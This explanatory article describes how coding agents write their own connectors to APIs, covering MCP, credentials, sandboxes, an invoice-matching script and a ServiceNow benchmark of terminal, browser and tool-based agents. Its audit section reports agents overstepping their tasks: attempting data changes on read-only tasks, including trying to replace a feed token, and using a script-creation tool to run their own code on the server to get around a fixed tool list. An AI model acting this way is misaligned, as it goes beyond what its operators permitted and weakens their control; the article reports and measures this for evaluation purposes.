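# How coding agents widen the data an AI system can reach

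## How did AI systems reach data before they could write code?

Coding agents, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, are AI systems that can write and run computer programs. Developers use them to build software, but an agent can also write a twenty-line script that signs in to a company's accounting service, downloads last month's invoices and adds them up. Before coding agents, an AI system could reach those invoices only if a developer had already built a link between it and the accounting service. Coding agents loosen this restriction, so an AI system can reach more data.

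### From a text model to a coding agent

Such a system is built around a large language model, which takes text as input and produces text as output. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the software around it has to resend the whole conversation every time, as the programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. Any information the model uses about a particular firm's invoices therefore has to be in the text it is sent.

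In 2024, people often copied data into AI systems by hand. David Soria Parra, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, recalled in Stack Overflow's podcast interview *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026) that he kept copying documents and code snippets into a chat application and copying the answers back out.

Tool calls make the copying unnecessary. A *tool call* is a model's request for one operation that a developer defined beforehand. In Willison's example, the developer writes a function that returns the weather for a city, and adds a note to the model's input that describes the function and how to request it. When a user asks about San Francisco, the model outputs a line with the names of the function and the city. The model cannot run anything itself, so the surrounding software, called the *harness*, finds that line in the output, runs the function, and adds the result (61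 degrees, partly cloudy) to the text from which the model continues. The harness also applies permissions, for instance by requiring the user's approval before it runs a command that would delete a file.

An *agent* is a language model that a harness runs in a loop. The model requests an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to produce its next request. Willison defines agents more briefly in *What is agentic engineering?*: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In Codex, the loop continues until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, and one question from the user can lead to hundreds of calls (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). An assistant that looks up a customer, finds two people with the same name and then checks their orders to tell them apart is an agent, even though it has written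 no code.

A *coding agent* also has a tool that runs code. The list of tools that Bolin prints includes a weather tool, which takes a latitude and a longitude, and a shell, which takes almost any command that a person could type into the computer's terminal. Developers defined both tools beforehand, but the weather tool returns only weather, whereas the shell can start a program that the agent wrote a few seconds earlier.

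A program of that sort can do damage, so a harness may run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and programs the running code can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code that lets code open and change files only in specific directories and connect only to approved servers. If a developer confined an agent to one project's folder, a faulty script could not overwrite the tax records in the next folder. A sandbox does not necessarily cover everything an agent does. According to Bolin, the one in Codex applies to the shell tool, and external tools have to enforce their own limits.

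### What a connector has to do

An *API* (application programming interface) is an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. In its glossary entry *API*, NIST, the American standards agency, describes such an interface as having a "well-defined syntax". For example, to get an invoice that a person would read on an accounting service's website, a program sends a request with the invoice number to a particular address, in the exact form the documentation prescribes, and receives the invoice as structured text.

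A *credential* is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of who is making a request, and its *scope* is the set of data and actions that it permits. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind many "sign in and allow access" screens, explains the point of scope with the example of a user who wants a printing service to print pictures from her account on a photo-sharing site. If she gives the printing service her password, it can reach everything in her account, and she can end that access only by changing the password. Under OAuth, she signs in with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service its own token, which might permit it to read one set of photos for an hour. The photo site checks the token when a request arrives.

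A *connector* is a program that links an AI system to one data source and handles sign-in and the format of requests. For example, a connector can let a chat assistant search a user's Google Drive. Mistral AI's *Connect the dots* (2026) lists the work involved in building one: finding the right API documentation, writing and maintaining the functions that the model can call, setting up OAuth, renewing expired tokens, and fixing "broken pagination". Many APIs return long lists in pages of perhaps 100 records each. A connector that stops after the first page will report 100 overdue invoices when there are 430, and nothing in the output will look wrong. The connector also has to handle outages and requests that the service refuses because it has received too many.

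Mistral AI sells a product that does this work for developers, so it has a reason to emphasize how tedious the work is, but the items on its list are real. Its sample connector for Salesforce, a customer database, is limited to reading accounts and contacts.

### Why connectors were scarce

Building one connector is ordinary software work, but each connector worked with only one AI system and one source, so many were needed. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes how the developers of an AI application that used ten tools had to build ten separate integrations, and the makers of a new tool had to write one for every AI application they wanted it to appear in.

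Connecting each of 10 AI systems to each of 50 sources would take 10 × 50 = 500 programs, and each program would need repair whenever its source changed its API. Engineers call this the N times M problem. Nobody needed all 500 programs. *SMCP* (2026), a paper on securing such connections, says that hand-built integrations were typically good enough for a small system with a single task, but became difficult when a system needed many different sources at once. Developers probably built connectors for the most popular pairings, such as those with a widely used document store, and skipped sources like a regional payroll service.

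Before writing any code, a developer in a closed ecosystem might have had to secure a business partnership with the data source's owner and then agree on an interface. This comes from an account, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer, of a 2025 talk by Theodora Chu on the origins of the shared standard that followed. At the other extreme, Mistral AI describes companies in which several teams each built much the same integration without sharing it.

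### What the Model Context Protocol changed

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is an open standard for offering tools and data to AI systems. It grew out of Soria Parra's irritation with copying and pasting. In Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025), another podcast interview, he dates the idea to about July 2024, when he took it to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers. They modelled it on the Language Server Protocol, which had solved the same problem for programmers' text editors. Before it, each editor needed its own support for each language, so good Java support in one editor was of no use in another. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 with ready-made connectors for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems.

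The standard divides the connector's job between two programs. An MCP server provides access to the data source and offers a list of tools with descriptions. An MCP client, inside the AI application, fetches the list so that the harness can pass it to the model. When the model requests a tool, the client sends the server a short message in a fixed format. In an example from the project's release notes, Model Context Protocol (2026), the message names the operation (a tool call), the tool ("search") and the argument ("otters"). The format is the same for every data source. An MCP server is in effect a connector that any AI system with an MCP client can use.

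This makes the number of implementations the sum of the AI systems and data sources instead of their product. Ten AI systems need ten clients and fifty sources need fifty servers, so 60 implementations replace 500.

Sign-in took longer to work out. The first version of MCP ran only on the user's own computer, where the server was a local program that already had the user's access. Once servers moved onto the internet, they needed to check who was calling, and the designers chose OAuth. Soria Parra told Stack Overflow that OAuth was a poor fit at first because it mostly relies on an arrangement made in advance between client and server, whereas MCP is meant to let any client connect to any server.

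Other companies quickly adopted the standard. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of a related protocol, dates adoption by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to early 2025, and Anthropic's donation of MCP to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software, to December 2025. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, and Anthropic's directory listed over 950 servers. The download figure is a poor measure of how much data AI systems can reach, because one developer's automated builds can download the kits many times. The directory is more informative but incomplete, because Anthropic has elsewhere put the number of community-built servers in the thousands.

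Even with thousands of MCP servers available, some data sources have none. Somebody still has to write a server for each of these, and a public directory won't list one for a firm's in-house stock database. Kenton Varda and Pai observe in *Code Mode*, a post for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, that almost every MCP server is just a wrapper around an existing API. So if a service has an API but no MCP server, the missing server may be a fairly simple program.

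### The three parts of an access path

That program is one of three things an AI system needs before it can read a source. The program must send requests in the form the source's API requires. The system also needs a network route from the machine it runs on to the machine that holds the data, and a credential that the source accepts. A working combination of the three is an *access path*. Varda and Pai describe the usual arrangement on most platforms in similar terms, with code that starts with general network access, sends requests to a specific service and attaches a key.

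Any one of the three can be missing while the other two are in place. A database inside a company network may have a working connector but no route from outside. Anthropic set out to close this gap in 2026 with "tunnels" from Claude into private networks. A public web service can be reached from anywhere but rejects callers without a valid key.

Before coding agents, an AI system often could not reach data because nobody had written the program to connect them. An employee might have a valid login and a laptop that could reach the service, but the AI assistant on that laptop could not read any records. Although nobody had designed this barrier to protect the data, it offered some protection, because building a connector gave somebody an occasion to review the access. A developer had to obtain a key and choose its scope, and might have to ask a colleague for both. Products for managing connectors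 now make this a formal step. Anthropic lets administrators authorise a connector once for a whole organisation, and Mistral AI keeps a central register of connectors and lets developers switch off individual tools, such as one that deletes files.

Older connectors gave people a chance to review them, but not every one was reviewed carefully. Mistral AI complains of integrations in "arbitrary code" that brought security risks and left companies unable to observe the traffic, which suggests the integrations received little scrutiny.

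A coding agent can easily supply the program, because it can read the API's documentation, write a script and run it. It does not by itself supply the route or the credential. In the system that Varda and Pai built, the agent writes code freely, but the code runs in a sandbox with no internet connection, and supervising software outside the sandbox holds the keys. The code can call only the MCP servers that somebody has connected, so the ability to write programs doesn't give the agent any new sources. A coding agent on an employee's laptop, with an open network connection and access to the employee's saved logins, has both a route and credentials, so the programs it writes can reach new sources.

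### An example: overdue invoices and support tickets

Suppose a firm asks its assistant which customers with an overdue invoice opened a support ticket this month. The invoices are in an accounting service and the tickets are in a helpdesk service. The assistant has a connector for the accounting service but not for the helpdesk. The helpdesk has a documented API on the public internet, and the firm's staff have accounts there. Its tickets contain whatever the customers typed.

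An assistant that can only use its connectors can retrieve the overdue invoices, which might belong to 40 customers, but it can't look up those customers' helpdesk tickets without a second connector. Somebody can search the helpdesk for the 40 names, or export the month's tickets and paste them into the chat, or the firm can pay a developer to build the connector.

If the assistant is a coding agent, it can write a script that downloads the month's tickets and matches them against the 40 customers. The script still needs the other two parts of the path, network access and a credential. If the sandbox blocks the helpdesk's address, the request never arrives, and if the agent has no credential that the helpdesk accepts, the helpdesk refuses the request. If the agent has both, the firm gets its list, and the assistant has read a month of support tickets even though no one at the firm considered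 whether it should.

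## How does an agent write its own connector?

An *agent-written connector* is a script that an agent writes to reach a data source it has no connector for. Like a programmer working with an unfamiliar service, the agent looks up how the API works, sends a small request, reads the reply, and changes the script until it retrieves the data.

Two published accounts describe in some detail how an agent wrote its own connector. One is a post from DataRobot, a company that sells software for building agents. Its employee Luke Shulman wanted to clean up a file listing which team owns which parts of the company's code, because some of those teams no longer existed. The code is on GitHub, a hosting service with a documented API. Shulman gave an agent eight general tools, for jobs such as searching files and running JavaScript, but none for GitHub. The agent wrote its own GitHub tools in a session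 of about an hour. The post is marketing and covers a single session, so it illustrates the process but gives little evidence of how often it succeeds.

The other account is *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents a terminal and 729 tasks on three business platforms. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which makes one of the platforms, a system firms use for internal IT requests. They published excerpts from the agents' logs, including the failures.

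### Finding the documentation

An API offers *endpoints*, each combining an address with a method, such as GET for reading a record or POST for creating one. Many services describe their endpoints in an *OpenAPI specification*, a file in a standard format that lists each endpoint with its parameters, reply structure and required type of sign-in. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) used specifications that ranged from a few hundred lines to more than 76,000.

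Popular APIs usually appear in a model's training data, so the model can attempt a request from memory. In an earlier study, Maninger's team found that models got most of these requests wrong. They chose the wrong endpoint, left out required parameters or added ones that didn't exist. In the 2026 paper, the team searched the specification for the endpoints that best matched each task and added those to the model's input. The models then made up fewer parameters but tended to add optional ones that the task didn't need. Correctness rose a lot on the team's synthetic tasks but hardly at all on tasks from real GitHub projects. The models in these tests had to write each request in one attempt, whereas an agent can send a request and see the result.

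An agent can search a specification for a word like "ticket" and read only the part around each match. Shulman saved GitHub's specification in the agent's folder and wrote no other guide to the API. For some of their experiments, Bechard and colleagues put a copy of ServiceNow's documentation, about 61,000 pages, on the agent's disk.

Documentation can also mislead an agent. In one of the ServiceNow tasks, the agent had to order a laptop with particular software options. Without documentation, it found an endpoint that placed the whole order in one request, and it finished in 7 tool calls. With documentation, it followed the documented procedure of adding the laptop to a cart and then checking out. That procedure dropped the software options, and the agent failed after 19 calls, 12 of which were searches of the documentation.

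### Signing in and sending a trial request

The script must send a credential with every request. Commonly, somebody stores the credential in an *environment variable*, a named value that programs on the computer can read, and the script reads it from there. Shulman created a GitHub token that could read the contents of one repository and propose changes to it. He stored it in a variable whose name began with a fixed prefix, and the harness showed the agent only variables with that prefix. Bechard and colleagues supplied the sign-in details for ServiceNow in a similar way. In both cases a person obtained the credential, and the agent only had to use it.

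Services that use OAuth take more work because of the sign-in page and the expiring tokens. A company can handle sign-in while the agent writes the rest of the connector. Zapier, which sells ready-made links between web applications, offers this in a software kit for coding agents that was in open beta in November 2026. The user connects an account to Zapier, and the agent's script sends its requests through Zapier, which attaches the credential, renews it and repeats failed requests. Zapier said scripts could call the APIs of about 3,600 applications this way. If the helpdesk from the invoice example were one of them, the agent could read its tickets without holding a key, but it would still have to work out which endpoint to call and what the reply meant.

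Before downloading anything large, the agent sends a trial request. Shulman's agent began with a script of five or ten lines that called GitHub's rate-limit endpoint, which reports how many more requests the caller may send. A successful reply meant the network route, the credential and the basic format all worked. When a trial request fails, the status code in the reply helps narrow down the cause. By convention, 401 means the service did not accept the credential, 403 means it recognised the caller but refused the request, 404 means it found nothing at that address, and 429 means the caller has sent too many requests.

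### Correcting mistakes

When a script fails, the harness returns the error to the model as text, and the model writes a new version. In Bechard and colleagues' study, one task was to order an iPad through ServiceNow. The agent's first attempts failed because the terminal misread the quotation marks in the order data, so the agent wrote the data to a temporary file and sent the file. It also got 404 errors from endpoints that didn't exist and tried others until one worked. A second agent, which could use only ready-made tools, found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it. It filed a support ticket instead, which didn't complete the task.

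Some mistakes produce no error message. In another ServiceNow task, an agent had to use an administrator feature to act as a different user. It found an endpoint with a suitable name and received status code 200, which means success. But nothing had changed, because the feature depends on data that the browser keeps during a session. None of the terminal agents worked this out.

A third case comes from ERPNext, a program for running a business. An agent had to allow a customer to receive invoices without a prior sales order, which meant changing the field `so_required` from 0 to 1, because 1 waives the requirement despite the field's name. The agent took the 0 to mean that sales orders weren't required, and left it alone. Another agent, with access to the documentation, read that such an exemption existed, looked up the field's full label, and set it correctly. Nothing in the API's replies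 would have alerted the first agent to its mistake. An agent can catch some failures of this sort by reading a record back after changing it, or by comparing the number of records downloaded with the total the service reports, but neither check would have helped here.

### A script for the overdue invoices

The firm in the running example wants to know which customers with an overdue invoice opened a support ticket this month. The figures that follow are invented. Suppose the accounting service holds 12,400 invoices, returns at most 100 per page and can't filter for overdue ones. The helpdesk received 3,150 tickets this month and returns 50 per page. After a few trial requests, the agent might write the Python script below. Text after a `#` is a comment for human readers. For simplicity, the script calls both services directly instead of using the firm's existing accounting connector.

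```python
import os, requests

def fetch_all(service, path, **filters):
    # The address and the key come from environment variables.
    address = os.environ[service + "_URL"] + path
    headers = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + os.environ[service + "_TOKEN"]}
    records, page = [], 1
    while page:
        reply = requests.get(address, headers=headers,
                             params={**filters, "page": page})
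        reply.raise_for_status()    # stop if the service refuses
        data = reply.json()
        records += data["records"]
        page = data["next_page"]    # empty on the last page
    return records

# Download every page of both lists.
invoices = fetch_all("ACCOUNTING", "/invoices", per_page=100)
tickets = fetch_all("HELPDESK", "/tickets", per_page=50,
                    created_from="2026-10-01")

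# Filter: note the email address on every overdue invoice.
overdue = {i["email"].lower() for i in invoices
           if i["status"] == "overdue"}

# Join: print one row for each ticket from one of those addresses.
for t in tickets:
    if t["email"].lower() in overdue:
        print(t["email"], t["number"], t["created"])
```

The function `fetch_all` requests one page after another until the service reports that there is no next page. That takes 12,400 / 100 = 124 requests for the invoices and 3,150 / 50 = 63 for the tickets, or 187 in all. The script then keeps the email addresses from overdue invoices and searches the tickets for them.

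The model reads only what the script prints. This matters because companies charge for models by the *token*, which in this sense is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and has nothing to do with the tokens used for signing in. If an invoice takes up 120 tokens and a ticket 200, passing every record through the model would cost

12,400 × 120 + 3,150 × 200 = 1,488,000 + 630,000 = 2,118,000 tokens,

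or about 2.1 million. If the script finds 41 matching tickets and prints each as a row of 30 tokens, the model reads 41 × 30 = 1,230 tokens. The agent also uses tokens to read the documentation and write the script, perhaps several thousand, and more if the first attempts fail. Even so, the script costs a small fraction of what it would cost to have the model read everything. It is also more reliable at this particular job, since a program that compares 3,150 addresses with a list won't skip one halfway down.

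The script can still give a wrong answer. If a customer's accounts department receives the invoices but a different employee writes to the helpdesk, the two email addresses differ and the script misses the match. It reports no error, and nothing in a list of 41 tickets shows that there should be 60. If the agent prints a few records from each service before writing the last step, it might notice that the addresses follow different patterns and match on the company's name instead.

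### Saving the script

Once a script works, the agent can save it so it doesn't have to repeat the search next month. Shulman's agent kept its working functions in a file called `tools.js`, and the harness loaded them at the start of the next session. One function, about twenty lines long, went through the repository and listed the files a given team owned. Once Shulman was satisfied with the functions, he switched the agent to a mode in which it could run them but not write new ones or change its own instructions.

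Anthropic recommends storing such functions with a file of written instructions, a combination it calls a *skill*. The instructions can be more valuable than the code. Bechard and colleagues let agents keep notes from one task to the next, and the agents produced 38 skill files across the three platforms. The procedure in each was typically a single API request. Most of the text described what had gone wrong and which API field corresponded to which label on the screen. For example, one file recorded that the permitted values for a change request's "impact" are in a different table from the one where an agent would look first, and that the agent should write a request's data to a file before sending it, to avoid the trouble with quotation marks. An agent that read this file created a change request in five tool calls, compared with eight for an agent without it.

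Saved scripts go out of date when a service changes its API, as ordinary connectors do. To limit the damage, the researchers told their agents to mark each new skill as unverified until it had worked on a later task, and to trust what they saw in the live system over the file's contents.

### Which kind of code adds new sources?

Companies say that several of their products have agents "write code" to use tools, but most of these products do not let an agent reach anything new. There are three arrangements to distinguish.

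With *ready-made tools*, the model requests one operation at a time. To go through the firm's invoices, it would call the accounting connector's listing tool 124 times and read every page.

With *code over ready-made tools*, the model writes a script that calls those same tools as functions. Cloudflare's Code Mode, which Varda and Pai built, converts the tools of each connected MCP server into TypeScript functions and gives the model a single tool that runs code. Anthropic proposed a variant in which each tool appears as a file in a folder, so the agent opens only the files it needs. Such a script can download all 124 pages of invoices, filter them and print the result, but it can't fetch the tickets unless somebody has connected an MCP server for the helpdesk.

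With *code over the network*, the script sends its own requests to any address the sandbox allows, as the invoice script does. This is the only one of the three arrangements that lets the agent add the helpdesk by itself, provided the agent has a credential.

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested all three approaches at Microsoft on simulated office work. For one set of tasks, they wrote a catalogue of 60 tools. One agent called the tools directly, another wrote Python programs that could act outside themselves only by calling those tools, and a third had only a shell. The agent with the shell scored highest, but the researchers still recommend the restricted programs for firms whose security or compliance rules require a fixed list of permitted actions.

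An agent can get much of the benefit of writing its own connector without writing code, if its tools are general enough. Bechard and colleagues gave one agent a single tool that sent any request the model specified to one platform's API. This agent couldn't run scripts or read documentation, yet it did about as well as the agent with a terminal, and far better than agents with large catalogues of narrow tools. So on a given platform, most of the benefit came from being free to choose any endpoint. But the tool worked only with that platform, and someone had to set up another for each new one. With a shell, an agent can reach a new service as soon as it has an address and a credential for it.

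### How much does code over ready-made tools save?

Cloudflare and Anthropic recommend code over ready-made tools mainly because it uses fewer tokens. With ordinary tool calls, the harness puts the description of every tool into the model's input, whether or not the task needs it, and every result passes through the model, even if the model only has to copy it into the next call. Anthropic's example is a request to fetch the transcript of a sales meeting from Google Drive and attach it to a customer's record in Salesforce. The model reads the transcript and then writes it out again for Salesforce, which could mean an extra 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A script can pass the text from one service to the other without the model reading it.

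Anthropic says that token use in that example falls from 150,000 to 2,000, a saving of 98.7%. This figure is often repeated, but it comes from an illustration Anthropic made up for the post, not from a benchmark. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) make the same point about Cloudflare's posts in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*

Measured savings are smaller. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that a feature of this kind reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297, in internal tests. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) found larger savings of 70 to 90% in an independent test with three openly available models and a simulated company with 42 tools.

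The results differ so much because the saving depends on how much unnecessary text the model would otherwise have read. In Anthropic's worked example for the feature, a manager asks which of 20 team members exceeded their travel budget. Each has 50 to 100 expense items, and the answer is two or three names, so a script saves the model a lot of reading. A script saves nothing on a question about one invoice. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found that code needed more tokens than ordinary tool calls for tasks with fewer than about 26 parallel calls, because the instructions for writing code are longer. Somebody also has to run and monitor a sandbox for the code, which ordinary tool calls don't require.

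### Are models better at code because they have seen more of it?

Before MCP existed, researchers used models to write programs that controlled robots and game characters, mostly with commands prepared in advance and little ability to react when something went wrong. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a general method called CodeAct. The model writes Python code, the harness runs it, and the output or error message goes back to the model. On 82 tasks that typically required several tools, the best model tested succeeded about 20 percentage points more often with code than with the next best format. The tools in that test were ready-made functions, but the paper also shows an agent using existing Python packages to download a table of data and analyse it, which is close to what coding agents do now.

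Varda and Pai suggest that code works well because models have read real programs from millions of open-source projects, whereas the only tool calls they have seen are artificial examples that their developers made for training. They introduce this explanation with "perhaps" at the start of their post and later state it as fact, but they report no test of it.

Wang and colleagues had proposed the same hypothesis and partly tested it. They asked 17 models to make a single call, so that loops and other advantages of code wouldn't affect the results, and compared Python with plain text and with JSON, the structured format of ordinary tool calls. Python gave the best results for 8 of the 17. Several of the strongest models did better with JSON, including a version of GPT-4 that was correct 83% of the time with JSON and 77% with Python. The researchers suspected that the companies behind those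 models had trained them specifically on JSON calls. If so, practice with a format does matter, but developers can remove this advantage of code by training models on JSON.

Later experiments don't settle the question either. Patel and colleagues compared the two formats on 14 newer models, using functions that only returned their inputs. Code did at least as well as JSON for 11 of them. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, did much worse with code because they wrote the symbol for a line break where the script needed an actual line break. These models had presumably been trained on a lot of code too, and the researchers don't identify the cause.

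Rai's experiment suggests a different factor, which is whether the model knows what a function will return. He removed the short descriptions of what each function would return, such as whether the result was a single record or a list. One model was hardly affected, but the success rates of the other two fell by 23 and 40 percentage points, to well below their rates with ordinary tool calls. The model has to name the fields of a result in its script before it has seen one, so a wrong guess breaks the script.

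None of these studies varied how much code a model had seen in training, so Cloudflare's explanation is plausible but untested. Rai's result is more useful to anyone who wants an agent to write a connector. An OpenAPI specification normally describes the replies as well as the requests, and where it doesn't, the agent can print one record before writing the rest of the script.

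## How well do such scripts work, compared with ready-made tools?

Bechard and colleagues found that agents writing their own API requests completed about three quarters of the tasks they were given. Agents with ready-made tools completed only about half as many. Agents with a web browser did about as well as those writing their own requests, but cost more.

The tasks were ordinary office operations, such as reporting an IT incident, ordering a laptop or cancelling a payment. There were 330 on ServiceNow, 192 on GitLab, which software teams use to manage their code, and 207 on ERPNext. Each agent received an instruction in plain language, with no link to the relevant page or record. The researchers restored the platform to the same starting data before every task, and afterwards a program checked whether the agent had made the requested change or given the correct answer.

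The paper compared three kinds of agent. One used the tools of an existing open-source MCP server, which offered 83 tools for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and 7 for ERPNext. Another operated the platform's website through a browser, by clicking and typing. The third had a terminal and a file system, and called the platform's API directly. None had documentation or saved notes in this comparison. The table shows the share of all 729 tasks that each agent completed, and the average cost of running the model per task.

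| Model | Ready-made tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

For three of the four models, success rates with the terminal and the browser were within about a point of each other. That is effectively a tie, since rates varied by up to about two points when the researchers repeated parts of the experiment. The browser cost two to eight times as much, because the model has to read a description of the page, and sometimes a screenshot, at every step.

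The terminal's lead over ready-made tools is much larger, at 35 to 40 points. Smaller models also do better with a terminal. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B, which anyone can download, completed 46% and 55% of the tasks with one, compared with 23% and 32% with ready-made tools.

### Why did the ready-made tools do worse?

Many tools that the tasks required didn't exist. The ServiceNow server had no tool for ordering from the catalogue, reading a dashboard chart or recording new hardware, among other things. These gaps ruled out 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. The ERPNext server could create, read and update records but not delete them.

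The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on the 444 tasks that all three kinds of agent could in principle complete. Agents with ready-made tools succeeded on 52 to 60% of them, while terminal agents stayed at 73 to 79%. The gap shrank to between 15 and 22 points, so missing tools account for roughly half of the original gap.

Much of the rest comes from tools that do exist but accept too little information. A tool for creating an incident might accept a handful of fields when the API behind it accepts dozens, so the agent can't set the other fields even if the task requires them.

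The terminal itself contributed little. In tests by Bechard and colleagues, the agent with a single general tool and no terminal, described earlier, completed 73.5% of all 729 tasks with Sonnet 4.6, at $0.15 per task, and 79.2% with Opus 4.6, at $0.25 per task. With both models, it did slightly better than the terminal agent and cost far less.

The results on ERPNext also suggest that open access to the API matters more than the terminal. The ERPNext server had only seven tools, but they worked on any type of record, and agents using them trailed the terminal agents by only 7 to 12 points. MCP doesn't prevent such access, because an MCP server could offer one general tool instead of 80 narrow ones.

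A terminal would probably help more on tasks with a lot of data. With the general tool, the question about overdue invoices would take 187 tool calls, and the model would have to read every record. Few of the study's tasks involved this much data, and the researchers say their comparison understates the terminal's benefit.

### What could the terminal agents not do?

Terminal agents failed all ten tasks that required an administrator to act as another user, whichever of the four models they used. Browser agents succeeded at these tasks 95% of the time, using two clicks. The terminal agents failed because of the session data described earlier, which a script could have captured and sent back.

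In another 40 ServiceNow tasks, agents had to report values shown on dashboard charts. A terminal agent can't see the chart, so it has to find the underlying tables and recalculate the value. Its answer may differ from the chart's because of rounding. Terminal agents got 39% of these tasks right. Browser agents, which could read the chart directly, did about as well, at 36%.

With both a terminal and a browser, an agent running on Opus 4.6 completed 81.4% of all tasks, more than with either tool alone. With Sonnet 4.6, the agent completed 72.0%, no better than with the terminal alone, and cost more than three times as much. On ServiceNow, the Sonnet agent made 82% of its tool calls through the browser, although it was instructed to prefer the terminal for work on data. It sometimes used 30 to 50 browser actions to filter a list, which takes a few API calls.

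### Did the agents change anything they shouldn't have?

The checking program only looked for the requested change, so an agent that created the right record and also deleted another would have passed. The researchers therefore went back and examined every request to change data in about 2,900 runs by terminal agents and as many by agents with ready-made tools.

Terminal agents sent 3.3 of these requests per task, compared with 1.2 for agents with ready-made tools. Most of the difference came from repeated attempts, and the platforms refused 31% of the terminal agents' requests. Harmful extra changes were rare. In 200 runs that called for exactly one new record, terminal agents created a duplicate twice, and the checking program counted one of those runs as a success. When a task only asked for information, terminal agents tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs, compared with 2 of 466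 for agents with ready-made tools. In one such task, the agent had to read the token for a private news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token.

Agents with ready-made tools exceeded their task in another way. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, no tool returned the data the agent needed, but one tool could create scripts on the ServiceNow server. The agent used it to run its own code there and fetch the data. A fixed list of tools therefore does little to limit an agent if one of the tools can run code.

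The audit covers the requests agents sent, not the state they left the platform in. It also comes from test systems where a mistaken change affected only one record. In a real company, a change to one record can automatically trigger other changes.

### How far do these results carry?

The researchers work for ServiceNow, which benefits if customers believe agents can work on its platform through the API. However, they published their tasks and code, and terminal agents also beat ready-made tools on GitLab and ERPNext. The researchers adapted the ServiceNow and GitLab tasks from benchmarks for browser agents, so the choice of tasks didn't favour the terminal.

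The figures for ready-made tools are less general because the researchers used popular MCP servers as they found them, without adding missing tools. A company that built a more complete server would get better results than the 33 to 39% measured for these servers.

Most of the tasks needed only a few API calls, and each involved a single system. The question about overdue invoices involves two systems and requires the agent to match customers between them, which the study didn't test. The study also used older models than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which other researchers were testing by October 2026. Stronger models would probably raise the scores of all three kinds of agent, but an agent that relies on ready-made tools would still be limited to the tools that exist.

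### From one answer to a connector that runs for years

If the firm wants its customer list once, for a meeting, the agent can write a script and somebody can check the result. It doesn't matter if the script stops working the next day. But if the firm wants the list every Monday for three years, the script has to keep working after everyone has stopped looking at it.

One option is to have the agent redo the whole task each week, but the ServiceNow study suggests that this would need supervision. Its ServiceNow tasks came in 33 types, each with ten versions that differed only in details such as names and values. With Opus 4.6, the terminal agent completed 79% of the individual tasks but got all ten versions right for only 41% of the types. With Sonnet 4.6, it got all ten right for 9% of the types.

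Saved notes and scripts help somewhat. When Sonnet 4.6 could keep them between tasks, its overall success rate rose from 72.7% to 76.1%, and the average cost fell from $0.56 to $0.38. The cost fell most on ServiceNow, by 44%. On GitLab it rose slightly, probably because the model already knew GitLab's API well. The researchers ran the tasks only once, in a fixed order and with one model, so these figures are rough.

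A saved script that runs without the agent is even more predictable, because its code is the same every week. But the services it calls may change, and companies that sell connectors argue that keeping up with those changes is most of the work.

### The integration vendors' objection

Fivetran, which sells ready-made connectors and runs them for its customers, concedes in *AI can build your data connector. Here’s what it can’t do* (2026) that an engineer with a coding agent can write the basics of a connector in an afternoon. It says the harder work comes afterwards. Besides the token renewal and error handling that any connector needs, somebody has to make each run fetch only new records, schedule the runs, notice when the source changes its data format, and respond when the connector breaks.

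Airbyte, which also supplies connectors, gives examples of what goes wrong. A field changes from text to a list, or a connector that worked for a few users exceeds the service's request limit when more people use it. Airbyte claims that a team with ten connectors of its own spends most of its effort maintaining them, but it bases this on one person's impressions of "dozens of companies" and gives no figures.

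A third vendor, Digibee, concedes more than the other two by recommending coding agents for one-time jobs with well-documented systems, such as exporting data from an API to a spreadsheet (*Why Claude Code can't handle integrations*, 2026). For regular use in a large company, it objects that a generated script comes with no audit record of what data moved, when and why, and that nobody is clearly responsible for the script's keys. It adds that the reasons for the script's design may be lost when the employee who requested it leaves.

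All three companies earn money when customers don't maintain their own connectors, and none of them provides measurements. Their products show that they don't object to AI-written connectors as such. Fivetran has a beta tool that generates a connector from a service's documentation, and the company tells customers to test the output themselves. Digibee's product uses AI to write the logic that links its ready-made connectors.

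Some items on the vendors' lists are ordinary code that an agent can write if asked, such as a loop that retries a failed request or code that logs every record it copies. Digibee's claim that agents have to work out every system from scratch each time is too strong, given the savings from notes in the ServiceNow study. The vendors' point about responsibility is stronger, because people still have to decide who will fix a script that breaks at the weekend.

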